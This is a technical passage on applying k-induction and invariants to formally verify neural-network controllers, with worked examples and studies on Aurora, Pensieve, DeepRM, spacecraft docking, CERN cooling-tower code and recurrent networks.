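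Like an inductive step, the query follows k copies of the network from an arbitrary state in a box around the target, but it does not assume that the states along the way are good. Mandal and colleagues ended up with 71 regions of the box, and Marabou proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. This shows that the spacecraft eventually starts to move towards the target, but proving that it docks requires a further property, which they left for later. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes less successful attempts on the same task, in which counterexamples kept appearing in a cone-shaped region where the spacecraft is close to the target along one axis and has to make elaborate manoeuvres.

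A nonlinear plant is harder to fit into such a query. Mandal and colleagues also tried polar coordinates, which make the property much simpler because the distance to the target is a single variable. But the equations of motion became highly nonlinear, and a tool that approximates such equations with linear pieces produced results too complex to use. One alternative is an SMT solver that handles nonlinear arithmetic, which Wooding and colleagues use. Another is to split the query between two solvers, as Zhou and Tripakis propose.

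### The forward condition in an endless loop

For a control loop, the forward condition fails at every k because the rule s' = f(s, N(s)) gives every state a successor. Any initial state therefore starts a path of any length, so I(s₀) ∧ Path(s₀, …, sₖ) always has a solution. Beyer and colleagues note that this check can only prove safety for loops that are finite and short. Amir and colleagues omit it, and their tool alternates between the base case and the inductive step, raising k when neither is conclusive.

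A pass should make an engineer suspicious. It can happen if the plant model contains a constraint that some states cannot meet, such as a speed limit written as an assumption. Runs that would exceed the limit then stop in the model, whereas the real plant would keep going.

If a mission has a fixed length, the loop does exit. Suppose a hospital limits the vancomycin controller to a ten-day course with a dose every twelve hours. The course has 20 ticks and 21 states, including the initial one. The forward condition first passes at k = 21, when no path is long enough, and by then the base case has checked all 21 states using 20 copies of the network. The proof is bounded model checking of the whole course, and the forward condition only confirms that no states remain to be checked. For the collision-avoidance system, which decides once a second, a two-minute encounter would need 120 copies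 of a 300-neuron network, or 36,000 neurons.

Sheeran and colleagues' older check for circuits, which stops once every path without repeated states has ended, does not need an exit. But it seldom helps with real-valued states. For example, the vehicle that starts at p = 5 is closer to the wall at every tick after the first, so no state repeats and the path never ends.

On a computer using double precision, rounding would bring the vehicle to rest at exactly p = 10 after about fifty ticks. But as Roy and colleagues point out, verifiers often treat networks as if they computed with real numbers, and then the vehicle never comes to rest. Even a verifier that modelled the rounding would need fifty-odd copies of the network and a condition for every pair of states, whereas the inductive step proved the same property at k = 2.

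### A true property that no depth can prove

In the vehicle example a little extra depth was enough. The next system has a single state variable x and again a network with one neuron, whose output is ReLU(3x − 2):

x' = 0.5·x + 0.5·ReLU(3x − 2)

The system starts with 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, and the property is x ≤ 10. Below x = 2/3 the neuron is off and x halves at every tick. Every real run stays in that region, so x never rises above 0.5 and the property holds by a wide margin. Above 2/3 the neuron is on and the rule becomes x' = 2x − 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives x' − 1 = 2·(x − 1), so the distance from 1 doubles at every tick. A state slightly above 1 therefore moves away slowly at first, then faster and faster.

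The inductive step fails at every k because the solver can choose a starting state close enough to 1:

| k | Good states | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 5.5, 10 | 19 |
| 3 | 3.25, 5.5, 10 | 19 |
| 4 | 2.125, 3.25, 5.5, 10 | 19 |

For any k, the run starts at 1 + 9/2ᵏ⁻¹. After j ticks the state is 1 + 9·2ʲ/2ᵏ⁻¹, which reaches 10 at j = k − 1 and 19 one tick later. At k = 10 the starting state is about 1.018. Since the state is a real number, the run can start as close to 1 as needed, so a counterexample exists for every k.

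Excluding repeated states does not help either, because none of the runs repeats a state. de Moura, Rueß and Sorea (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking and Induction*, prove that k-induction with this exclusion is complete exactly when the remaining paths have a maximum length. Many infinite-state systems have no such maximum.

The older stopping check can pass here, but only in a stricter form that Sheeran and colleagues also describe. This form ignores paths that return to an initial state, since a shorter path starting from that state covers the rest of the run. From 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 the next state is 0.5·x, which lies in the same range, so no path remains and the check passes immediately. This works because the set of initial states is an inductive invariant. If the system started with 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 instead, x would leave that range at the first tick and never return, and the check would fail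 at every k.

The polyhedral invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 contains the initial states and proves the property in one step. For any x in this range, the neuron's output also lies between 0 and 1. Half of x and half of the output are then each between 0 and 0.5, so the next state is between 0 and 1. A verifier can establish this from simple bounds, without splitting the range at 2/3. Any upper limit from 0.5 to 1 would work. With 0.9, for example, the next state is at most 0.8, which leaves some room for rounding error. A limit between 1 and 10 is not inductive, because the state at the limit moves above it.

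A weaker fact would also be enough for the inductive step. If the solver may assume x ≤ 5.5, then the next state is at most 2·5.5 − 1 = 10, and k = 1 succeeds. But k-induction cannot prove x ≤ 5.5 either, because runs that start just above 1 are counterexamples to the inductive step for both x ≤ 5.5 and x ≤ 10. Assuming x ≤ 5.5 without proof would therefore leave the problem unsolved. An invariant has to exclude the states just above 1 and also pass its own inductive check.

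Removing counterexamples as they appear does not produce such an invariant. De Moura and colleagues strengthen a property automatically by excluding the states that lead to a violation within k steps. With k = 1, their method lowers the limit on x here from 10 to 5.5, then to 3.25 and 2.125. The limits approach 1 but never reach it, so each new property fails in the same way.

### When a proof needs both

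Increasing k and adding a polyhedral invariant can also together prove a property that neither can prove alone. De Moura and colleagues give the example of an integer x that starts at 0 and grows by 2 at every step, with the property x ≠ 3. The property is true because x is always even, but k-induction fails at every k because the solver can start at a low enough odd number and count up to 3. At k = 3, for instance, it can start at −3 and pass through −1 and 1 before reaching 3.

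No polyhedral invariant makes the proof work at k = 1, because any convex set that contains 0 and 2 also contains 1, and 1 moves to 3. With the invariant x ≥ 0, however, k = 2 is enough. A run with two good states before the violation would have to start at −1, which the invariant excludes. Without the invariant, the run could be extended backward indefinitely.

Beyer and colleagues show the same interplay between invariant strength and k in a program whose variable s cycles through the values 1 to 4, with an assertion that applies only when s is 1. Without invariants, the proof fails at every k because the solver can start with s = −k and count up. The invariant s ≥ 1, which a basic analysis of variable ranges finds, lets the proof succeed at k = 4. A stronger invariant that also relates the program's two counters reduces this to k = 2, and a complete description of the reachable states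 would reduce it to k = 1.

On the full set of 2,814 programs, CPAchecker's k-induction gave 1,036 correct answers without invariants and 1,981 with invariants that it kept refining during the run. The average k of the successful safety proofs was 2.4 in both cases.

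## The case that the control loop supplies the loop

A feed-forward network contains no loop, but the program that runs it does. Written as code, a controller and its plant look like this:

```
s = initial state;
while (true) {
    assert(P(s));
    u = N(s);        /* affine maps and max(0, z), no loop inside */
    s = f(s, u);     /* the plant's response */
}
```

On this view, `N(s)` is another statement in the loop body, like `sn = sn + a` in the summation program. Unrolling the loop copies the network along with the plant, and the induction is over clock ticks, not network layers. Amir and colleagues include the network in the step relation, so the system can move from s to s' if the network, given s, outputs an action that can lead to s' in the environment. k-induction works with any step relation, so it needs no special rule for networks.

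Another reason for this view is practical. A controller's decisions change what it reads next, so many requirements concern a sequence of decisions, such as "if the connection stays clear, the sending rate eventually goes up". A query about a single pass of the network cannot express such a requirement. Two sets of experiments tested the view, one on controllers for computer systems and one on a spacecraft. They are not fully independent, because Guy Amir and Guy Katz worked on both, and the Marabou verifier was used each time.

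### Why computer systems came first

The tool in the first set, whiRL 2.0, extends an earlier version from *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021). Its designers were worried about controllers that learn in one environment and work in another. For example, a congestion controller may train on simulated connections and then manage traffic on the real Internet, where routes change and new senders appear without warning. Good training results are weak evidence that it will perform well under those conditions.

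Eliyahu and colleagues also saw reasons why their controllers could be easier to verify than vision networks. The controllers read a few statistics that experts had chosen by hand, rather than raw pixels, so the networks can be small enough for a verifier to handle. The inputs also have a plain meaning, so an engineer can write "no packet loss" as a condition on particular numbers. Because most of the input is a record of recent history, it is easy to describe how one input turns into the next.

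Version 2.0 alternates the first version's bounded model checking with k-induction. It also adds a search for bounds and a way to ignore irrelevant inputs.

### How whiRL 2.0 proves that something eventually happens

Most of the tool's k-induction proofs concern liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute such a requirement, because the good event might still come later. The query therefore looks for k states in a row of which none is good:

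Path(s₁, …, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ)

Here G(s) means that the state s is good, and s₁ can be any state. If the formula has no solution, every run contains a good state at least once in every k ticks. This guarantee is stronger than "eventually" because it sets a deadline. In this formula k counts states, so a query with k = 1 contains one pass of the network and no step of the loop.

For Aurora, the congestion controller, a state is a window of ten past decisions with three statistics for each, so five unconnected copies of the network would have 150 inputs. But consecutive windows share nine of their ten entries, and the equations that tie the windows together reduce the total to 42 inputs, with 30 for the first copy and three for each of the other four.

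A user can also tell whiRL 2.0 to ignore some input fields. The verifier then lets those fields take any value, which adds behaviour that the real system may not have. A proof still holds for the real system, since it covers more cases than necessary. If a counterexample does not hold for the real system, the tool goes back to the original query.

### Aurora raises and lowers its rate in time

Aurora's three statistics measure how fast packet delay is changing, how the average delay compares with the lowest delay so far, and how the sending rate compares with the rate at which packets arrive. The last two are ratios that never fall below 1. All 30 numbers feed a single hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

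The first property is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent. "Excellent" means that throughout the window the delay is steady and close to its minimum, and packets arrive as fast as Aurora sends them. Amir and colleagues proved this property at k = 2 within a few seconds, so under these conditions Aurora never goes two ticks in a row without raising its rate. The first version of whiRL had already found excellent conditions in which Aurora lowers its rate, so Aurora can still fail to raise its rate on a single tick.

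The second property is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor. The proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer. Conditions count as poor only when Aurora is sending at least twice as fast as packets arrive while the delay stays close to its minimum. This describes a connection with small buffers, which drops excess packets instead of queueing them. The proof does not cover congestion on connections with large buffers, where it shows up as growing delay.

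These are proofs for runs of any length, which the earlier tool could not provide. But the main difficulty of k-induction, counterexamples that start from unreachable states, does not arise with Aurora. A congestion controller should recover from any situation, so Amir and colleagues treat every state as an initial state. Every state is therefore reachable, and an invariant would have nothing to exclude.

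The formal conditions also barely model the plant. They keep the incoming statistics within a range but do not relate them to the rate Aurora has just chosen. Only the shared history links one tick to the next. The result therefore does not depend on any model of the Internet, which is an advantage, but it holds only while the conditions are met. If Aurora keeps raising its rate, a real connection will eventually fill up, and the first property will no longer apply.

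### Bounds from binary search

Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions, and whiRL 2.0 uses a binary search to find how large such a mistake can be. The user fixes the input ranges and a precision η, and the tool repeatedly runs the verifier to check whether the output can fall to a given value or below.

Suppose the lowest possible output is −3.3, the search starts between −16 and 0, and η is 1. The verifier finds no input that gives −8 or less, and none that gives −4 or less. It finds inputs that give −2 or less and −3 or less, but none that gives −3.5 or less. The gap between −3 and −3.5 is smaller than η, so the search stops after five queries and returns −3.5 as a value that the output never reaches. Halving the range is valid because if no input gives −4 or less, none gives −8 or less either.

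A second search varies the inputs to find a threshold L such that Aurora always lowers its rate when all ten ratios of sending rate to arrival rate lie between L and a chosen maximum. Both searches finish within seconds.

The second search also found differences between controllers that could not be seen from their training rewards. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora until each earned about the same reward as the original. Some copies reacted to the highest ratio in the window relative to the lowest, and failed to slow down only when the highest was at least twice the lowest. Others reacted to the absolute values.

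The bounds that Amir and colleagues call invariants are much simpler than the ones PIPS derives for C programs. Each bound limits one output or one group of inputs, which the user chooses. Each query contains a single copy of the network, so the search never checks whether a step of the loop leaves the set. The bounds hold in every state that meets the input conditions and could in principle serve as assumptions in an inductive step, but the published proofs do not use them that way. The Aurora study uses k-induction and the search for bounds to answer separate questions, so it does not test the combination that made DepthK stronger than k-induction alone.

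### Pensieve and DeepRM

Pensieve chooses the bitrate of a streamed video's next segment from six levels between 300 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second. Its input is 25 numbers, including the download times of the last eight segments and the amount of video in the viewer's buffer. Because every video ends, all of Pensieve's runs are finite and every requirement on it is a safety property.

Amir and colleagues proved a property that, as they describe it, requires Pensieve to lower the quality when downloads are slow and the buffer is small. k-induction succeeded at k = 1, and the queries took about 20 minutes in total. The earlier tool had neither proved this property nor found a violation.

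The proof assumes that each four-second segment takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, so the video never arrives faster than the viewer watches it. It also assumes that all eight past downloads take the same time, which varies in steps of 0.1 seconds, that the buffer holds exactly one segment, and that the last segment had the second-lowest quality. The formal conclusion is also weaker than the description, because it only rules out Pensieve picking the highest of the six quality levels. A controller that moved up from the second level to the fifth would satisfy it.

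With k = 1, this proof does not use the loop. It shows that a single decision is acceptable for every listed input, which any network verifier can check without induction. Of the three systems, whiRL 2.0 proved a safety property by k-induction only on Pensieve, so no safety proof in the experiments depends on the loop repeating.

The third system, DeepRM, assigns jobs in a computing cluster, and its analysis used no k-induction. DeepRM can start one of five queued jobs or wait. Earlier work had found cases where it did not rank waiting highest even though the cluster had no free resources. By letting the resource levels take any value, Amir and colleagues proved within seconds that the failure is more general. Whenever the queue contains five identical jobs, DeepRM ranks starting job number two above waiting, however busy the cluster is. This is a useful finding about a bad controller, but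 it again comes from a single pass of the network.

### Docking a spacecraft

The docking study has a physical plant, and its queries follow the network through up to twelve ticks. A small spacecraft, the deputy, has to reach another one, the chief, which stays at the origin of the coordinate system. The deputy's state consists of its position (x, y) and its velocity (vₓ, v_y), and the network chooses the thrusts Fₓ and F_y. The x-axis points away from Earth and the y-axis points along the orbit. The accelerations are

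aₓ = 2n·v_y + 3n²·x + Fₓ/m and a_y = −2n·vₓ + F_y/m,

where m = 12 kg is the deputy's mass and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief circles Earth, about one orbit every 102 minutes. At x = 25 metres, the term 3n²·x is roughly a thousandth of the acceleration that one newton of thrust produces. At close range, therefore, the deputy behaves almost like a mass in empty space.

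The deputy must eventually enter a circle of radius 0.5 metres around the chief, and its speed must stay below a limit that falls from about 0.21 metres per second at a distance of 5 metres to 0.2 at the chief. Mandal and colleagues replace the circle with a square that fits inside it to keep the conditions linear. They apply k-induction only to the requirement to enter the circle, and leave the speed limit, which is the safety property here, to a separate proof by certificate.

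### A controller redesigned for its proof

Mandal and colleagues first tried an existing network from a published benchmark. Queries were slow, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k they tried. One counterexample starts at x = 0.53 and y = 0.51 metres, just outside the docking circle, with almost no speed. From there the network steers the deputy steadily away from the chief and turns it around only after many ticks. This is a real flaw in the network, so a stronger solver would not have removed the counterexample.

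They then changed the network and its training:

| | Benchmark controller | Redesigned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 2 layers of 20 neurons |
| Activation function | tanh, a smooth curve | ReLU |
| Inputs | position, velocity, speed and speed limit | position and velocity |
| Starting distance in training | up to 150 m | up to 5 m |
| Docking distance in training | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
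| Distance in the reward | straight line | \|x\| + \|y\| |

ReLU keeps the network piecewise linear, which Marabou needs. The new distance matches the one in the property they wanted to prove, so training rewards the behaviour that the verifier later checks. If d is the distance |x| + |y|, each tick earns the increase in

2·2^(−d/5) + 2·2^(−d/0.5).

The first term halves every 5 metres and the second every half metre. Moving from 5 to 4.5 metres earns about 0.07, while moving from 1 to 0.5 metres earns about 0.62. Moving the opposite way loses the same amount, so drifting away near the target, as the benchmark controller did, is heavily penalised.

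The new controller flies almost straight to the chief from the starting point of the old counterexample. Mandal and colleagues attribute much of this to the reward, though they changed several things and did not test them separately.

Designing a controller with its proof in mind is reasonable, because a company that needs a certified controller can choose how to train it. In this case, the network that was easier to verify also flew a better path. But the result does not show that k-induction can certify a network that someone else has already trained. The redesign also made the task easier by training on starting distances of up to 5 metres instead of 150. Mandal and colleagues describe the return to larger distances as ongoing work.

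### Seventy-one regions and an unfinished argument

A proof of progress needs a quantity that keeps falling. Distance alone doesn't work, because a spacecraft that is already moving away gets farther away before it can reverse direction. Mandal and colleagues therefore prove that after k ticks, either the distance |x| + |y| or the speed |vₓ| + |v_y| has dropped by more than some positive ε.

This rules out a deputy that never gets closer, because its speed would have to drop by more than ε repeatedly. If ε were 0.01 metres per second and the speed started at 0.4, the speed would be negative by the 40th drop, which is impossible.

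The verifier checked all positions up to 25 metres from the chief along each axis, with velocities of up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. Mandal and colleagues divided the positions into 25 regions, tried values of k from 1 to 20, and split a region further whenever the verifier ran out of time on it, which produced the 71 regions. The mean k was 5. At k = 12, the largest value needed, the query contains 480 ReLU neurons, twice as many as the hardest Aurora query.

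Half of the 71 regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The mean was 194 seconds, and the total was almost four hours. The regions near the chief were the hardest and needed the most splitting. As a further check, Mandal and colleagues simulated runs from random starting points, and the property held in all of them.

The second property, which Mandal and colleagues left unproved, is that once the deputy starts to move closer, its distance drops by at least ε within some number of ticks.

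Even both properties together would not guarantee docking if k can differ from state to state. Suppose a tick lasts one second, ignore the small orbital terms, and let the deputy cycle through three states:

1. It is at rest, 10 metres from the chief.
2. It is 9.9 metres away and approaching at 0.2 metres per second.
3. It is 9.9 metres away and receding at 0.2 metres per second, and one tick later it is back in the first state.

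With ε = 0.05, the first property holds everywhere in the cycle. From the first state, the distance drops after one tick, and from the other two states, the speed drops to zero within two ticks. The second property applies only in the first state, and it holds there because the next tick brings the deputy closer. Yet the deputy never docks, so a complete proof needs a quantity that falls over the whole run and never goes back up.

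The argument applies the first property repeatedly, which also requires the deputy to be inside the checked region each time. Mandal and colleagues do not prove that it stays there. If the deputy drifts beyond 25 metres or exceeds 0.2 metres per second in either direction, the 71 results no longer apply.

### Applications since 2024

The docking problem came from a US Air Force research programme. The programme's final account, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025), calls the verification of the docking network a state-of-the-art achievement. It adds that the work shows the limits of current methods, which can handle only systems with few inputs and outputs and relatively simple dynamics. Kerianne Hobbs also co-wrote the docking study, so this is an insider's assessment. The account describes guarantees of eventual docking and no crash,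 which match the results of the certificate method and go beyond what k-induction established.

For its more complex tasks, such as inspecting a satellite with several spacecraft, the programme relied on a filter that checks every command during flight. If a command would break one of 14 constraints, the filter changes it before it reaches the thrusters. Hobbs and colleagues consider this approach particularly useful when a controller is too complex to verify completely in advance.

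k-induction has not become a standard method for neural controllers. Marzari and colleagues do not include it in their 2026 classification of ways to verify trained policies. Their comparison lists three methods that reason over several steps, based on Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and temporal logic. It lists Marabou, the solver in both sets of experiments, as a tool for single decisions. They also note that verification over several steps still has no standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell how k-induction would compare.

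The newest work with k-induction uses it for certificates. In the study by Wooding and colleagues, the neural network is the barrier certificate, and the system it certifies is a fixed rule for the next state, with no controller network. A training program proposes a certificate, an SMT solver looks for states that violate the conditions, and the program trains again with those states added. The rule comes from a single recorded run without noise and a list of the mathematical terms that might appear in it. Their results on three nonlinear systems support the idea that looking several steps ahead can make a certificate easier to find, but Wooding and colleagues do not show how to handle k copies of a controller.

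As of December 2026, no published study seems to combine k-induction, automatically inferred polyhedral invariants and a neural network that controls a physical plant. Zhou and Tripakis use inductive invariants for such systems, but only with one-step induction. The docking problem would be a natural test because it lacks a proof that the deputy stays in the checked region, which a suitable invariant could provide. That region is a polyhedron with eight faces, two for each of the four state variables, but it is unlikely to be inductive, because a deputy moving outwards at the edge will normally leave the region before the thrusters can stop it. The invariant would need sloping faces that allow less outward speed near the edge, as p + v ≤ 10 did for the vehicle approaching the wall.

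## The case that a network gives induction nothing to unwind

The objection that a feed-forward network has no repeated steps for k-induction to work on rests on familiar premises, though nobody seems to have published it in full. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (2023), a study of the logic that networks can express, describes such a network as a series of layers without loops. In their survey of ESBMC, Dantas and colleagues present k-induction as a way to prove unbounded programs correct, and a network on its own is not an unbounded program.

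### Loops that always finish

Compiled network code does contain loops, but they only go through neurons and weights. In C, a layer with three inputs and eight neurons looks like this:

```
for (i = 0; i < 8; i++) {
    temp = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 3; j++) temp = temp + x[j] * w[j][i];
    y[i] = max(0, temp);
}
```

The outer loop makes eight passes and the inner loop makes three for each neuron, which gives 24 multiplications. The counters i and j do not depend on the input x, so these numbers are the same for every run. Eight copies of the outer body, each containing three copies of the inner one, therefore cover every run completely. The forward condition, which an endless control loop can never satisfy, then holds and completes the proof. The inductive step is not needed, and the procedure reduces to bounded model checking. Rocha and colleagues note that bounded model checking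 can prove a program correct if someone knows a bound that unrolls every loop completely, and in a network the layer sizes give that bound.

Some researchers already check neural networks without an inductive step. *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (Sena, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of ESBMC for graphics processors to search for slightly altered images that a network misclassifies. The tool alternates between only the base case and the forward condition as it raises k. *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same two checks.

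An inductive proof about these inner loops can also be much weaker than unrolling. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8 and no bias, and each input lies between 0 and 1. Unrolling gives an upper limit on `temp` of 0 before the first pass, then 0.5, 0.5 and 1.3 after the three passes. An inductive proof needs a single polyhedron over j and `temp` that holds after every pass. Because a polyhedron is convex, its upper limit on `temp` cannot rise faster on a later pass than on an earlier one. The last pass can add 0.8, so the limit must rise by at least 0.8 on every pass, and the best final limit the proof can give is 2.4. A separate limit for each pass would give 1.3, but computing them one by one is the same as unrolling the loop.

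### No common step between layers

Induction over layers is no easier, because each layer has its own weights. For example, a network might have two layers of one neuron each, where the first doubles its input and the second divides it by four. If the input lies between 0 and 1, the output is at most 0.5. But a single invariant that both layers preserve has to contain the numbers from 0 to 1 and the double of every number it contains, so it has no upper bound.

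A separate limit for each stage does work, with 1 for the input, 2 after the first layer and 0.5 after the second. Network verifiers compute such limits layer by layer. But each layer needs its own calculation, whereas induction saves work by covering every step with one calculation.

A network can be built with layers that repeat a step. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) shows how to encode short programs as feed-forward networks. The network for a for-loop contains B + 1 identical copies of a block of layers and a counter that makes the surplus copies have no effect. Induction over the copies would be possible, but their number is fixed, so unrolling would also finish. Ordinary training also gives no reason to expect identical layers.

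### The loop around the network

The objection holds for a network in isolation, but a controller runs inside a second loop. A study at the physics laboratory CERN, *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023), had to deal with both kinds of loop. It examined a preliminary network for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. The network reads three temperatures and chooses a fan speed and one of three operating modes. It has four hidden layers of eight neurons each and runs on a programmable logic controller.

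Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the model checker CBMC to unroll the network's loops nine times and the controller's cycle twice. Nine was enough for the network because its size limits each loop to at most eight passes. They unrolled the controller's cycle twice because they wanted to know whether a small change in temperature between two cycles could change the operating mode. No number of copies of the cycle would cover every run of the controller.

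The study also shows how much the choice of solver affects the time needed to check a single pass. CERN's PLCverif, which passed the code to CBMC, took an average of 4,932 seconds to determine whether a given mode could occur. The general-purpose solver Z3 took 454 seconds, and the network verifier nnenum took less than one second. But nnenum could not compare two cycles or handle a condition on both the mode and the fan speed. Because the temperatures had limited ranges and one decimal place, the researchers could also run the network on all 273,921 combinations, which settled every property in 288 seconds. They found that the fan speed could leave its required 60% to 100% range in ventilation mode, and a simulation of the controller confirmed the fault.

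Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left the closed loop of network and cooling tower to future work. CERN's later slides, *BE ICS activities*, list the network as not yet deployed.

A newer tool, which Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) present in *ESBMC-PLC+* as a successor to PLCverif, can prove properties for an unlimited number of cycles. It turns the controller's cycle into a `while(true)` loop, places the property inside the loop and applies k-induction. The test programs are ordinary industrial programs with timers and counters, and none contains a neural network. But the tool accepts Structured Text, including real numbers and arrays. Structured Text is the standard form of the language in which CERN wrote its network, so a network controller would be a natural next test.

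Putting the network in a `while(true)` loop does not by itself answer the objection, though. Dantas and colleagues let every sensor input take any value at the start of each cycle, but induction is still useful for their programs because timers and counters keep their values from one cycle to the next. A feed-forward network stores nothing, so if its inputs can also change freely, the cycles are unrelated and a proof about one pass covers them all. Induction becomes useful when something connects the cycles, such as a model of the plant or Aurora's window of past measurements.

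A k-induction tool also has to treat the two kinds of loop differently. The algorithm by Rocha and colleagues uses the same k for every loop in a program. With eight neurons in a layer, the base case cannot follow an execution through the network until k reaches 8. By then the algorithm has also made eight copies of the control loop, each with its own copy of the network, even if the proof needs only two. For a layer of 256 neurons, it would make 256 copies. The inductive step would be worse still, because it would assign arbitrary values to running sums such as `temp`, so the network could output almost anything.

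Fully unrolling the network's own loops before k-induction starts avoids both problems. The closed-loop formulas already assume this, since N(s) stands for one complete pass through the network.

### Software verifiers on network code

Applying induction only to the control loop leaves the whole network inside the loop body. The summation loop's body had two additions, while the hidden layers of CERN's small network alone need 216 multiplications and 32 ReLU operations.

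Software verifiers such as ESBMC and CBMC are attractive for this task because they can analyse the code that will actually run, including its rounding. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested six leading verifiers on 607 properties of C code and 32 networks, allowing up to 15 minutes per property. All six gave many wrong verdicts, and about half of the "unknown" results were timeouts on the larger networks.

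The tools have changed since then, and in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) expanded the benchmark to 912 problems with known answers, of which 450 are safe. They tested the 2024 versions of eight verifiers, which on average answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly.

| Type of code | Problems | Correct | Wrong |
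|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Four sets of purpose-built networks | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Control networks from reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probabilities | 35 | 0% | 0% |

CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but 305 of these were bug reports, and it also reported 121 bugs that did not exist. About half of the problems contain a bug, so a tool that reports bugs too readily will often be right. CBMC's 66 correct proofs are therefore a better measure of its ability. ESBMC produced 76 correct proofs, found 86 bugs and made no mistakes.

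The most relevant networks here are the controllers, which balance a pole on a cart, fly an aircraft in formation and dock a spacecraft. They have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 problems, and the other seven tools solved none. Each problem covers a single forward pass through the network, without a plant model or a second time step.

ESBMC reached its limit on even smaller networks. In one set, each network has two main layers of 4 to 24 neurons, and ESBMC proved safety only for those with four neurons per layer. The loops in this code have fixed bounds, so a lack of loop invariants does not explain the timeouts. One pass through the network is already too much arithmetic for the solver. A software verifier is therefore unlikely, at present, to complete a k-induction proof that needs several passes.

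Earlier versions of ESBMC had a different problem. In 2022 and 2023, the number of "safe" verdicts on this benchmark rose sharply, and many of them were wrong. The developers traced the errors to a faulty implementation of k-induction, which they found only after the first benchmark came out. Although a correct inductive step does no harm on code whose loops all finish, a faulty one can end the search early with a false proof. After the repair, wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero.

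Progress since then has been uneven:

| ESBMC version | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

Everyone who ran this comparison also works on ESBMC, so they had little reason to make it look bad. They conclude that current software verifiers are not ready for neural networks, and they plan to borrow methods from network verifiers, such as linear bounds and splitting. For now, a closed-loop proof is more practical when a network verifier handles the loop body, as in the experiments on Aurora and the docking spacecraft.

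### Networks that contain a loop of their own

Some networks do repeat a step internally. One kind applies the same layer repeatedly until its values settle. For example, if the layer computes z' = max(0, 0.5·z + 1) and starts at z = 0, the values are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The number of passes may have no fixed bound, so the objection doesn't apply to these networks.

However, an ordinary loop invariant suits such a network poorly because it has to contain every value along the way, from 0 upwards, although only the final value near 2 matters. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) identifies this as an inherent source of imprecision in standard loop analysis and develops a method that avoids it.

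Recurrent networks are a more important exception for control. Their memory units store a neuron's value and feed it back into the next pass. The usual way to verify them was to unroll them into one copy of the network per time step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) replaced the copies with an inductive invariant.

Their smallest example has one memory unit m, which starts at 0. At each step the network reads an input x between −3 and 3, outputs max(0, m + x) and stores the output in m. The question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. Unrolling would need five copies of the network. Jacoby and colleagues instead use the invariant m ≤ 3·(t − 1), where t is the number of the current step:

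1. At t = 1 the invariant requires m ≤ 0, which holds because m starts at 0.
2. If m ≤ 3·(t − 1), then the output is at most 3·(t − 1) + 3 = 3·t. This becomes the value of m at step t + 1, where the invariant allows exactly 3·t.
3. Up to t = 5 the output is therefore at most 15, so it cannot reach 16.

The tool passes the second and third points to Marabou as ordinary queries about a feed-forward network, with m and t as additional inputs. The network in these queries stays the same size regardless of the number of steps.

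The invariant is a linear inequality in m and t, so it describes a polyhedron. The tool fixes the invariant's form as m ≤ α·(t − 1) and searches for the slope α. If the one-step inductive check fails, the slope is too small and the tool raises it. If the check succeeds but the property does not follow, the tool lowers it. When several memory units feed into each other, changing one slope can invalidate another, so the tool uses an optimisation solver to find slopes that work together, still using one-step induction.

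On one small speaker-recognition network, the tool solved a problem with 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds, while an unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also tested six networks of about 220 neurons, on sequences of 2 to 20 steps, to see whether small changes to a recording could make the network rank its second-choice speaker first. In 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%), the tool proved that this could not happen, with a median time of about five seconds. The other 931 cases were inconclusive.

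The method proved fewer cases for longer sequences because its limits keep growing with t, while the real values usually do not. Suppose the memory unit follows m' = max(0, 0.5·m + x), with x at most 1. Then m never exceeds 2, and m ≤ 2 is an inductive invariant because 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. But the form m ≤ α·(t − 1) cannot express a constant limit. The smallest α that works is 1, which allows m to reach 19 at step 20. Proving a controller safe for all time would require a constant limit, so this form of invariant would have to change.

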